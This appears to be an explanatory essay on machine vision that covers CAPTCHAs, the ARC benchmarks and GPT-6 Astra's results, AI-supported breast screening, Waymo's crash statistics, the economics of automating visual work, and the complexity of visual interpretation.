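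Narrow solutions kept appearing partly because of how CAPTCHAs work. A computer has to produce and grade every puzzle, so the puzzles follow a recipe that a programmer can study. In 2002 Malik thought the most challenging CAPTCHA would show very different pictures with one idea in common. His example was a photograph of a woman, a Picasso-like painting of one, and an evening gown and shoes by themselves. A computer of the time couldn't invent such sets, and the rules required any stored collection to be public, so an attacker could look up the pictures. To prevent that, the designers would have to distort the pictures, and the puzzle would then partly test something other than finding the shared idea.

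### Puzzles that nobody can practise

Chollet (2019) tried to rule out narrow solutions from the start. He argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Playing chess well is evidence of general intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game, but not in a program built to play it.

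Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but by his definition the first is far more intelligent.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of 1,000 puzzles that he made by hand. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and the same rule changes the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right within three tries. The puzzles rely only on ideas that Chollet thinks people have from birth or soon after, such as objects, small numbers, goals and basic geometry. They use no language or pictures of real things. He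 kept 200 of the puzzles private.

In one of his puzzles, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. The smaller puzzle below uses the same idea, with 0 for an empty square, 2 for red and 8 for blue.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 0 0 8 0 0 | 0 0 2 8 0 0 |
| Second example | 0 8 0 0 0 2 | 0 8 2 0 0 0 |
| Test | 2 2 0 0 0 8 | ? |

The first example alone might mean "move red two squares to the right". The second rules that out, because red moves three squares to the left. Both fit "red slides towards blue until they touch". They also fit "put one red square next to the blue one and clear the rest", which would give 0 0 0 0 2 8 for the test. Most people would answer 0 0 0 2 2 8, because they see the two adjacent red squares as one object, and objects don't normally shrink when they slide. The examples never show this, so the solver has to assume it, just as a viewer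 has to make assumptions to choose between the many scenes that could have produced an image.

Von Ahn and colleagues had considered another kind of abstract picture puzzle, devised by Mikhail Bongard, but noted that programs already solved those better than people did. They were a published set that programmers could prepare for. Chollet made his ARC puzzles by hand so that there would be no recipe to work out, and kept some private so that developers couldn't write a solution to each one. Making puzzles by hand would make ARC impractical as a CAPTCHA, since a busy website would use up a thousand of them almost at once. Plesner and colleagues still suggested it as a promising basis for one in 2024, when people solved 80% of the puzzles and the best programs solved 31%.

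### From 0.26% to 99.9% in six months

That gap has closed too. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98.5% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a later set in the same format. Several earlier models had scored nearly as well.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, and then apply this to harder levels. Chollet had listed the lack of interaction among ARC's weaknesses in 2019. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions they take. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026) reported that the best AI systems scored 0.26% in March, although people could solve every game.

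Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one test setup and 62.7% in another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, tested the model in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
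| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. In the other setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. In this second setup, the model hardly needed extra reasoning effort, and it used about half as many tokens on the games it solved in both. Much of its trouble in the standard setup therefore seems to have been in retaining what it had worked out.

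ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, and thinks a future human-level system should be able to pass under those conditions. The 99.9% figure is a fairer comparison with people, because the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves. With its own memory features and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median is a fairly demanding standard because it includes only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

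Such a score is hard to explain by memorisation because the games are hidden, though developers can still practise on the public games and similar ones. It is less certain how far the ability extends. OpenAI lists its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The test setup may account for part of that drop, but high scores at finding the rule behind a few examples evidently didn't guarantee success at finding the rules of a game. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and ARC Prize doesn't claim from the latest result that GPT-6 Astra has reached human-level AI.

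### How much of ARC is vision

Printing the sliding puzzle above as digits loses no information. Chollet describes ARC's grids as grids of symbols, which people usually see as colours. A number from a camera could come from a dark surface or one in shadow, but a 2 in an ARC grid has no such ambiguity, so ARC leaves out the inverse problem.

People do solve the puzzles by eye. A break in a symmetrical pattern stands out on a coloured 20 × 20 grid but would be tedious to find in 400 printed digits. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls the puzzles "visual analogy" tasks. But a program that receives the grid as symbols doesn't need vision, though it still has to reason about space. GPT-6 Astra's notes from one ARC-AGI-3 game record the player at (24,20), facing west and carrying nothing. Once a model has a scene in that form, the remaining task is to work out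 the rules and plan.

The same model's scores on ordinary pictures support this distinction. It almost completed ARC-AGI-3 even though it trailed people at counting and at telling similar things apart in the September tests of basic vision.

### Choosing a task by the gap

New gaps are still easy to find, as BabyVision and ActiveVision showed. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues designed 27 new kinds of puzzle to replace the broken CAPTCHAs, and the AI agents they tested scored in single digits. They had tried candidate puzzles on a model and on people and kept the ones that people could solve but the model could not, so the low scores partly result from this selection. Not every failure was visual. In one jigsaw puzzle, the agent clicked the submit button without ever trying to drag a piece.

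*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a test that depends more directly on seeing. Each clip hides a word, an object or a moving person in a field of drifting dots. A single frame shows almost nothing, but the shape appears when the clip plays because its dots move differently from the rest. Project Prakash's newly sighted patients also relied on motion to tell overlapping shapes apart. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time, while the best agent scored 16.8%, about the same as guessing (16.7%).

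Without the background dots, the task was much easier for the agents, which suggests that they could handle the web page and the questions. The failures on the full test don't show that the agents can't perceive motion. They worked from screenshots and may have failed because they saw too few frames, whereas a single screenshot may be enough when there is no background. The models also date from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and the paper does not claim that machines will always fail.

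The history of CAPTCHAs and ARC gives little reason to expect machines to keep failing tasks that people find easy. Failure on such a task shows that machines lack something, which may be a general ability, a memory feature or a few thousand training examples. Designers can narrow this down by keeping the test items secret, varying them in ways that developers can't anticipate, and checking whether a successful program can do anything else. CAPTCHAs had only weak safeguards of this kind, and some programs passed them with general object recognition while others passed without it. ARC-AGI-3 has stronger safeguards, so success on it is better evidence of an ability to learn.

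ARC Prize describes its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AI. Each version of its benchmark measures one gap that the designers chose because AI had not yet closed it, so a low score at launch is weak evidence of how many other gaps remain. The effort needed to find the next gap might be more informative, but to measure it, designers would have to report how many candidate tasks they tried and discarded.

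## Breast screening and driving: how useful machine vision is

The inventors of CAPTCHAs wanted attackers to solve problems that mattered outside the test. Reading breast scans and driving are two such problems, and researchers can now measure how many cancers machine vision finds and how many crashes it avoids. Both seem to support the view that vision is the most useful problem in AI. Studies of the cost of replacing people's visual work with machines support that view less.

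### One radiologist instead of two

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, and fewer than one in a hundred has cancer. Two radiologists traditionally read every scan, but these specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues tested an AI-supported alternative in a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women and published the results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

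For half the women, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the other half, a program gave each scan a risk score. Scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the program was Transpara, a convolutional neural network like the one that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

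| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final round. They matter because a program could find more cancers simply by picking up tumours that would never have caused trouble. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish that the rate fell. It did narrowly rule out a rise of 20% or more, as it was designed to do.

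The published percentages also show where the improvement came from. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The share of cancers found at screening is

found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

which gives 80.5% if the AI group had about 338 cancers found at screening, and 73.8% if the other group had about 262. So screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at the next screening, in which case the women gained up to two years. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm. The trial's follow-up was too short to tell these apart, though the AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

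The saving in labour is clearer. According to the cancer news site ecancer, an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found that AI cut the reading workload by 44%. If double reading means two readings per scan, the AI group needed about 1.1, so only about one scan in eight got a second reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that in the same analysis, false alarms were equally common in the two groups, at 1.5%.

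The trial compared a program and one radiologist with two radiologists, so it doesn't show how the program would do alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared AI alone with the first human reader on about 116,000 cases. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, while the human reader found 7.5. It would have recalled 6.5% of the women for more tests, against 5.5% for the human reader. For every 1,000 women screened, that is about two more cancers found and ten more recalls, which many doctors might accept.

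Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which detections are real. The rarity of cancer makes this worse. Suppose 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and a tool flags 90% of them, along with 5% of the healthy women. It will flag about 5 women with cancer and 50 without, so about ten out of eleven flags will be false. The Swedish trial avoided this problem by using the program to decide which scans needed less attention as well as which needed more.

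### Ten years after Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though Inside Story's fuller quotation has him adding, "It might be ten years." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice about how many doctors to train.

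Ten years later, the prediction looks roughly right for breast scans, at least judging by cancers found and ignoring the extra recalls, but the advice was bad. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than when the forecast was made, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Their number grew only slightly faster than the population. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* counts 11.5 radiologists per 100,000 Americans in 2022, up from 11.1 in 2010.

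Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors, monitoring patients and, for some, carrying out procedures. Case loads also grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Suppose reading takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI cuts that part by 44%, as in the Swedish trial. Total work per case then falls by about 18%. With 25% more cases, total work is 0.82 × 1.25 = 1.03 times what it was before, so the hospital needs slightly more radiologists.

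Researchers disagree about how much demand has grown. The economist David Cutler and colleagues argued in 2026 that declining use of imaging had allowed the country to manage without more radiologists. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) presents a reply from the Neiman Institute, which studies the economics of radiology. The institute objects that Cutler relied heavily on data ending in 2016 and that CT and MRI use has risen substantially since.

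Rules also protect radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if a program missed a tumour. Scans also require people to take them, and O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists than is normal for a labour market of its size. Radiologists' employment could therefore have held up even if programs had read every scan perfectly, so it is a poor measure of how good machine vision is.

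According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now concedes that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the speed of change, but says he was right about the direction.

### What a car has to see

A radiologist can take another minute over a difficult scan, but a car in traffic has a fraction of a second to find the edges of its lane, read the traffic lights, detect everyone nearby, and estimate their distance and where they will go next. A human driver does nearly all of this by eye. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, puts cameras on its cars but also uses other instruments for part of this work.

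One of these is lidar, which sends out pulses of laser light and times their return:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

Lidar can distinguish the adult from the child in the pinhole camera example, whose images were equally tall. A laser pulse returns from the adult, 10 m away, in about 67 billionths of a second and from the child, 5 m away, in about 33. The person's height can then be calculated from the distance and the height of the image. Lidar measures distance instead of inferring it, and it works in the dark.

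Radar does something similar with radio waves. The waves change frequency when they bounce off a moving object, so radar can directly measure the object's speed towards or away from the car. They also pass through fog better than light does. The third aid is a detailed map of the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The map shows where the next traffic light should be, so the car only has to check its colour, which is much easier than finding every light in an unfamiliar street.

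Self-driving cars still need cameras to see the colour of a traffic light, the writing on a temporary sign and a police officer's hand signals. No sensor measures what a person intends to do. In Malik's example of a skateboarder who confused a Tesla, knowing the exact distance to the skateboarder would not have made the person's movements easier to predict.

Tesla relies on cameras, and began to drop radar from its new cars in 2021. Supporters of this approach argue that people drive using their eyes, that roads were designed for human drivers, and that cameras are cheap enough to put on every car. The argument has some merit, but it assumes that software can infer depth and motion about as reliably as a brain does. The main argument for using several sensors is that they fail in different circumstances. If cameras miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and lidar misses one in 1,000, and the failures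 are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10 million. The real rate would be higher, because conditions such as heavy rain affect both.

### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

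| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

A peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles reached similar conclusions. Waymo reports that the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

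American police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report all of its own. To make the comparison fair, the company raises the human injury rate. It doesn't do this for serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there. It also leaves motorways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so even the adjusted figures don't show how the system would do on an unmapped mountain road in snow.

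It is also hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better vision. Human drivers get drunk, look at their phones and run red lights, and a computer that saw no better than they do would still avoid many of their crashes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. This smaller reduction makes sense if many of the 88 were other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which better vision could do little to prevent.

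The figures also don't show whether a car needs lidar, because every Waymo has it. To settle that, someone would have to run a camera-only fleet for a similar distance on the same streets and count its crashes by the same rules.

### Billions of correct looks

An image classifier that is right 99% of the time sounds excellent, and the winner of the last ImageNet contest didn't manage that even with five guesses. Driving demands far more. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a driver has one every 4.8 million miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that takes about 238,000 hours. If a car's vision system interprets the scene ten times a second, it does so

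238,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = about 8.6 billion times

for each serious crash that a human driver would have.

A system can be allowed more than one mistake in 8.6 billion looks, because most mistakes are harmless and the next look, a tenth of a second later, usually corrects them. The dangerous mistakes are repeated from frame to frame. If the training pictures contained nobody carrying a mattress across a road, the program may fail to recognise such a person in every frame until it is too late to brake. This failure would barely change the average score on a test set of ordinary street scenes, because that score depends almost entirely on common situations.

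Rare events also make safety slow to prove. Suppose a type of crash happens r times per mile on average. The chance of driving N miles without one is about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN = 3. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive 300 million miles without any. If one occurred, the company would need about 475 million miles in all. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so Waymo has driven enough to show a good deal about injuries but still rather little about deaths.

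The percentages imply that Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, though one or two more crashes would noticeably change Waymo's rate.

In an earlier update, when its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

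### Why a bakery keeps its bakers' eyes

Hospitals and taxi companies have many similar images to process, but most workplaces don't. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, tried to find out which visual tasks American firms could have automated profitably at the prices of the time. They searched a government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and identified 414 in non-farm businesses that a vision program might do, such as inspecting products for damage. They then asked people familiar with the work how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated what it would cost to build and run a program that accurate for five years.

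Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their effort checking the quality of ingredients. A program that took over the checking would save

5 × $48,000 × 6% = $14,400 a year.

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm would pay $1,765,000 to develop a system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it. At their discount rate of 5% a year, the engineering costs about $2.9 million over five years, excluding data and computing. The time bakers spend checking costs about $95,000 over the same period, including benefits. On these figures, a bakery would need about 150 bakers to break even. Under the study's "bare-bones" assumptions of free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it would still need nearly 40.

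Across all firms, the study concluded that automation would be profitable for only 23% of the wages spent on visual tasks. Brookings puts the share of these tasks that could technically be automated at 80%, and attributes the difference to the "last mile" of adapting a system to each business. Even doubling the value of the program's work raised the profitable share only to 30%.

Those estimates describe a period when a firm usually had to train its own program for each task. Two years later, some of the same researchers revised the model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). In the new version, a firm can also buy a less accurate program and keep people for the remaining work. This often makes sense, because the last few points of accuracy are the most expensive. When sorting into two categories, such as damaged and undamaged, a small AI model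 could replace 80% of the labour and a medium-sized one 91%. With 500 categories, the figures were 35% and 75%.

If every firm builds its own system, Li and colleagues find it worthwhile to automate 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. The 23% estimate came from a model with different assumptions, so 10.8% does not represent a fall. If one system serves a whole industry group, the figure rises to 96.7%, and if one serves the entire economy, to 99.6%. It rises because many more users split the cost of building each system, not because the systems see better.

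The 99.6% figure is an upper limit because it assumes that a single system suits every workplace where people do the same task, whereas bakeries differ in their lighting and flour. Still, multimodal models have brought such a system closer. A baker can now photograph a doubtful batch of nuts with a phone and ask a general-purpose model about it, without an engineering project. If each picture cost one cent, 200 a day would come to $730 a year, well below the $14,400 that the checking costs. The bakery would still have to find out whether the model detects mould as reliably as a baker does, and someone would have to spend time taking the pictures.

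### Compared with language and code

Visual tasks make up a small part of paid work. Svanberg and colleagues found that 36% of jobs in American businesses involve at least one task that computer vision might do, but these tasks account for only 1.6% of pay. In Li and colleagues' newer model, the tasks worth automating account for less than 4% of all pay, even when the whole economy shares one system. For comparison, Svanberg and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks.

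The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of wages and the other counts a task even if a language model could do only a little of it. But even on the pessimistic assumption that language models saved a tenth of the time on half of all tasks, they would save 5% of working time if the tasks took equally long. That is more than vision would save by doing every visual task in either study.

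Language systems also take much less work to fit to each workplace. Contracts, emails and computer programs are already digital, so nobody has to install a camera or adjust the lights, and the same model can serve lawyers and programmers. Once someone has written a program, it can run on any number of computers. Language systems that write code can also make vision cheaper, since engineering is a large part of the cost of a vision system. The effect may be limited, though. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed that engineering costs fell to a fifth, the share of visual work worth automating rose to 33% at most.

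Wages are an incomplete measure of value, and they understate the value of vision in particular. Finding a cancer two years earlier can be worth far more to a patient than the few minutes of a radiologist's time it takes. A vision program also can't replace a taxi driver by itself, so a count of purely visual tasks probably captures little of vision's contribution to safer driving. Judged by paid work, vision is less useful than language and code, which reach much more of the economy. But judged by lives saved, a few narrow applications of vision may be among the most valuable uses of AI.

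### How little of the scene these systems need

Neither application requires full scene interpretation. The mammography program has to produce a score and mark areas in a standard kind of image, taken from standard angles. This requires no understanding of what a hospital is, or that the result will frighten someone. Driving requires more, because the car has to predict what other people will do, but it can often respond to uncertainty by slowing down. A driver who sees a man with bolt cutters beside a bicycle needs to judge whether he is about to step into the road, but doesn't need to work out whether the bicycle is his.

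Engineers also remove much of the difficulty before the program starts. A map reduces the number of surprises, and a second radiologist reads the scans that look most dangerous. A laser measures distances that a camera would have to infer, so when a Waymo stops for a child, it does so partly because it has a sensor that human drivers lack. These aids make the systems more useful, but they also make the systems' success weaker evidence of general ability.

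The simplest check is to give a system a different task. The mammography program cannot identify a dog, and Waymo's record doesn't show whether its software could follow the joke in the Obama photograph. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra can discuss almost any scene but does much worse than specialist models on microscope slides. A hospital choosing a program to read scans would therefore learn more from a trial on its own patients than from any test of how well the program understands the world.

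## The cases compared: hardest, most useful, or most informative

People chose the problems in the earlier cases for quite different reasons, and what they learned often had little to do with those reasons.

| Case | Why people chose it | What success took | What success showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks at MIT, 1966 | Summer workers could divide it up, and it might be a landmark | Finding edges and matching shapes to names | Programs could interpret blocks, but the methods did not carry over to richer scenes |
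| The Obama photograph, 2012 | Getting the joke takes a lot of knowledge | That knowledge, or having read an explanation | Very little, because explanations were online |
| ImageNet | People wanted to search photographs, and humans were good at naming things | A million labelled pictures and a deep network | Neural networks could learn what to measure |
| BabyVision and ActiveVision | People found the puzzles easy and models failed | Exact tracing, counting and comparing, or code that does part of it | On BabyVision, that better training helps a lot; no model has yet come near people on ActiveVision |
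| Children's head cameras | Children learn from what they see and hear | For depth and outlines, a method that uses motion | Some kinds of seeing need only weeks of video |
| CAPTCHAs | A computer could mark them but not pass them | Sometimes general recognition, sometimes only 13 kinds of object | Programs could pass that CAPTCHA |
| ARC | Nobody could practise the exact puzzles | Working out unfamiliar rules and remembering them | An ability to learn new games |
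| Breast screening | Radiologists are scarce | A reliable risk score for one kind of X-ray | Most scans need only one radiologist |
| Driving | Crashes injure people | Cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps | Far fewer injuries on mapped city streets |

Of the cases compared, breast screening has the results that best match its purpose, and its row contains almost nothing about intelligence. ImageNet's results match its purpose poorly, because the most important one was evidence for neural networks in general.

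The claim that vision is the hardest problem in AI is also ambiguous. It could mean that vision takes the most computation, that it has taken researchers the most work, that it is where machines are furthest behind people, or that solving it requires solving the rest of AI.

### What the proofs of difficulty cover

Computer scientists often measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. By this measure, interpreting even a drawing of toy blocks is hard. Suppose a program must decide whether a clean drawing of straight lines could show a set of solid, flat-faced objects. It can try giving each line one of four labels: an edge that sticks out, an edge that folds in, or the outline of an object on one side of the line or the other. A drawing of a single cube has nine lines, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 ways to label it, and a drawing with 100 lines has about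 10⁶⁰. The rules for how lines can meet at a corner exclude nearly all of these, but the program still has to find a labelling that breaks no rule.

In *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes*, Kirousis and Papadimitriou (1988) proved that deciding whether a real scene could have produced such a drawing is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every drawing. The result holds even if the scene has no shadows and no more than three planes meet at any point. A few years earlier, Marr had credited the work on blocks with essentially solving the interpretation of such drawings. Both can be right, because the programs worked on the drawings people gave them and the proof concerns the hardest possible drawings.

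Vision researcher John Tsotsos obtained a similar result for visual search, the task of finding a target in a picture. A program that cannot tell which pixels belong together might have to consider every possible set of them. A picture of only 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. In *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, Tsotsos (1989) proved that this unguided search is NP-complete, whereas a search guided by the task takes time proportional to the number of items on display. For example, someone looking for a red ball can check each item once.

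Kube (1991) stated the main objection in the title of a paper, *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*. Faster methods exist if the answer does not have to be exact. Tsotsos replied that those methods rely on parts with no counterpart in the brain and do not match how long people take. But in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017) he concluded that the brain must be solving a different problem from the one in the proof. People usually accept an answer that is good enough, and most things they look for occupy one connected region. In the 10 × 10 picture, a region can have about 100 positions and 10 sizes, which leaves 1,000 candidates instead of 2¹⁰⁰. This concedes much of what matters in Kube's objection, because the proof then describes a task that human vision does not perform.

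Ordinary scenes are also easier than the worst ones, at least for a program that uses knowledge about them. *Random Polyhedral Scenes* (Solbach, Voland and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments from the 1990s that generated random flat-faced scenes and timed programs that labelled the drawings. The typical time grew exponentially for a program that searched blindly, but only in proportion to the number of corners for one that used knowledge of the task. Random scenes rarely contain the arrangements that make some drawings very hard to label.

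The necessary knowledge can be modest. Fast methods exist for scenes in which every edge runs in one of three perpendicular directions, as in most buildings. For other flat-faced scenes, a program given the possible edge directions can label the drawing in time proportional to the number of lines. Such knowledge is closer to the general facts about the world that Marr relied on than to Minsky and Papert's knowledge of particular objects.

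Solbach and colleagues ask whether extra views of a scene would change the result, and how a program should choose the next view. They quote two researchers who suggested in 1971 that a program could walk around an object or prod it to resolve what is ambiguous in one picture. The proofs assume a single image, so they have limited bearing on an observer who can move.

The complexity proofs also give no reason to single out vision. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete too. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on boards of any size takes exponential time, which nobody has proved for interpreting line drawings. By this measure, chess is harder than seeing blocks, the reverse of Moravec's ordering. These proofs apply to brains and computers alike, so they can't explain why one is better than the other at a given problem.

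### Birds, noise and the moving frontier

Sixty years of research is more direct evidence that vision is hard, but it goes out of date quickly. In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis (2013) describes a program from the leading conferences of 2010 and 2011 that sorted pictures of birds into ducks, herons, hawks, owls and songbirds. It classified about 40% of them correctly. Davis thought accuracy on such tasks tended to level off well below human ability, after which a gain of 3% took months of work.

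The xkcd comic that mentions a couple of undergraduates appeared a year later. In it, a programmer asked to check whether a photo shows a bird requests a research team and five years. In *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, Willison (2024) calls the same task "trivially easy" and lists several ready-made ways to do it. Davis had described the limits of the older methods fairly, but the Toronto network had already won the ImageNet contest by then.

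Researchers have also made the opposite mistake. Jon Barron, who works on 3D reconstruction at Google, recalls in *Scholars & Big Models* (2023) that around 2010 almost everyone in computer vision thought removing noise from images and reconstructing scenes in 3D were solved problems. Training networks to remove noise later became central to image generators. Reconstruction also improved greatly with NeRF, which trains a network on photographs of a scene to predict how the scene looks from other positions.

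Barron draws a technology's progress as an S-shaped curve and describes choosing a research problem as a bet on one's position along it. By that account, bird recognition was just starting the steep part of the curve in 2013, though it appeared to have reached the flat top. Years of slow progress can mean that a problem is deep, that the tools are missing, or that everyone is using the wrong method, and researchers working on the problem at the time can't easily tell which.

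The present gap between people and machines is easier to measure, but it varies by task, and even a wide gap can close within months. On ARC-AGI-3, an enormous gap in March had almost disappeared by September.

### Is vision AI-complete?

Davis's discussion of a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen is a good argument for calling vision AI-complete. The sink in the picture looks like a flat metal plate, but a viewer recognizes it as a sink because it is in a kitchen counter and has a tap. The viewer also infers a table under the yellow tablecloth and pegs behind the hanging scissors, and can tell from the position of a handle whether something will slide out or swing open. Explaining a film scene, such as the one with the horse's head in *The Godfather*, takes far more background knowledge. Davis concluded that many visual tasks require reasoning about the real world, so slow progress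 in reasoning would also slow progress in vision.

That part of the argument has held up well. Scene interpretation improved greatly when developers connected vision models to language models, which supplied much of the missing knowledge. But AI-completeness is the stronger claim that a machine could not see as well as a person without also having the rest of human intelligence.

The models of 2026 complicate the theory that solving vision requires general intelligence. They can discuss a busy scene but lose track of a rope at its second crossing, so interpreting a scene evidently doesn't require all of human eyesight. These models aren't counterexamples, because they haven't solved vision, but their remaining failures don't fit the theory well. Following a rope or counting loops takes hardly any general knowledge, and animals do comparable things without the rest of human intelligence. A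 hawk, for example, can track a vole through grass. The models do relatively well on the visual tasks that depend most on general intelligence.

Another problem with the NP-completeness analogy is that it makes hearing AI-complete as well as vision, along with any other channel through which someone can ask a question. A problem is NP-complete partly because one can translate every other problem in its class into it. One can translate other problems into vision too, for example by photographing an exam paper and asking for the answers. A system that always got them right would have to know mathematics, law and history, but its vision would only have to read the text, which GPT-6 Astra already does as well as people.

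### The Riemann hypothesis and the rope

Research mathematics has long been an obvious rival to computer vision as the hardest problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

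This looks like an extreme form of Moravec's paradox. AI settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for 167 years, while leading models were still worse than people at counting. But the visual tests used different, older models. The September tests allow a cleaner comparison, because GPT-6 Astra scored above people on visual mathematics and below them on counting. So a single model's reasoning can still be more advanced than its perception.

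Moravec's paradox works less well as a rule for which abilities machines acquire first. Programs could read postal codes, identify dogs and score mammograms years before they produced important mathematics. Moravec pictured machine ability as water rising over a landscape, with theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on a peak, but each skill covers a range of difficulty. Machines could handle simple proofs and clear photographs of dogs long before the Riemann hypothesis, and they still could not do the rope task in July.

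Moravec's evolutionary argument doesn't explain the timing of the mathematical results. Mathematics suits machine learning because people have written a great deal of it down and a proof checker can grade any number of attempts. Tracing a rope through a tangle lacks that written record, but it can also be graded automatically, since a program can generate each tangle along with the correct route. If Qwen's large improvement on BabyVision came from this kind of practice, the remaining gap in basic vision may be due more to developers' priorities than to any special difficulty of vision.

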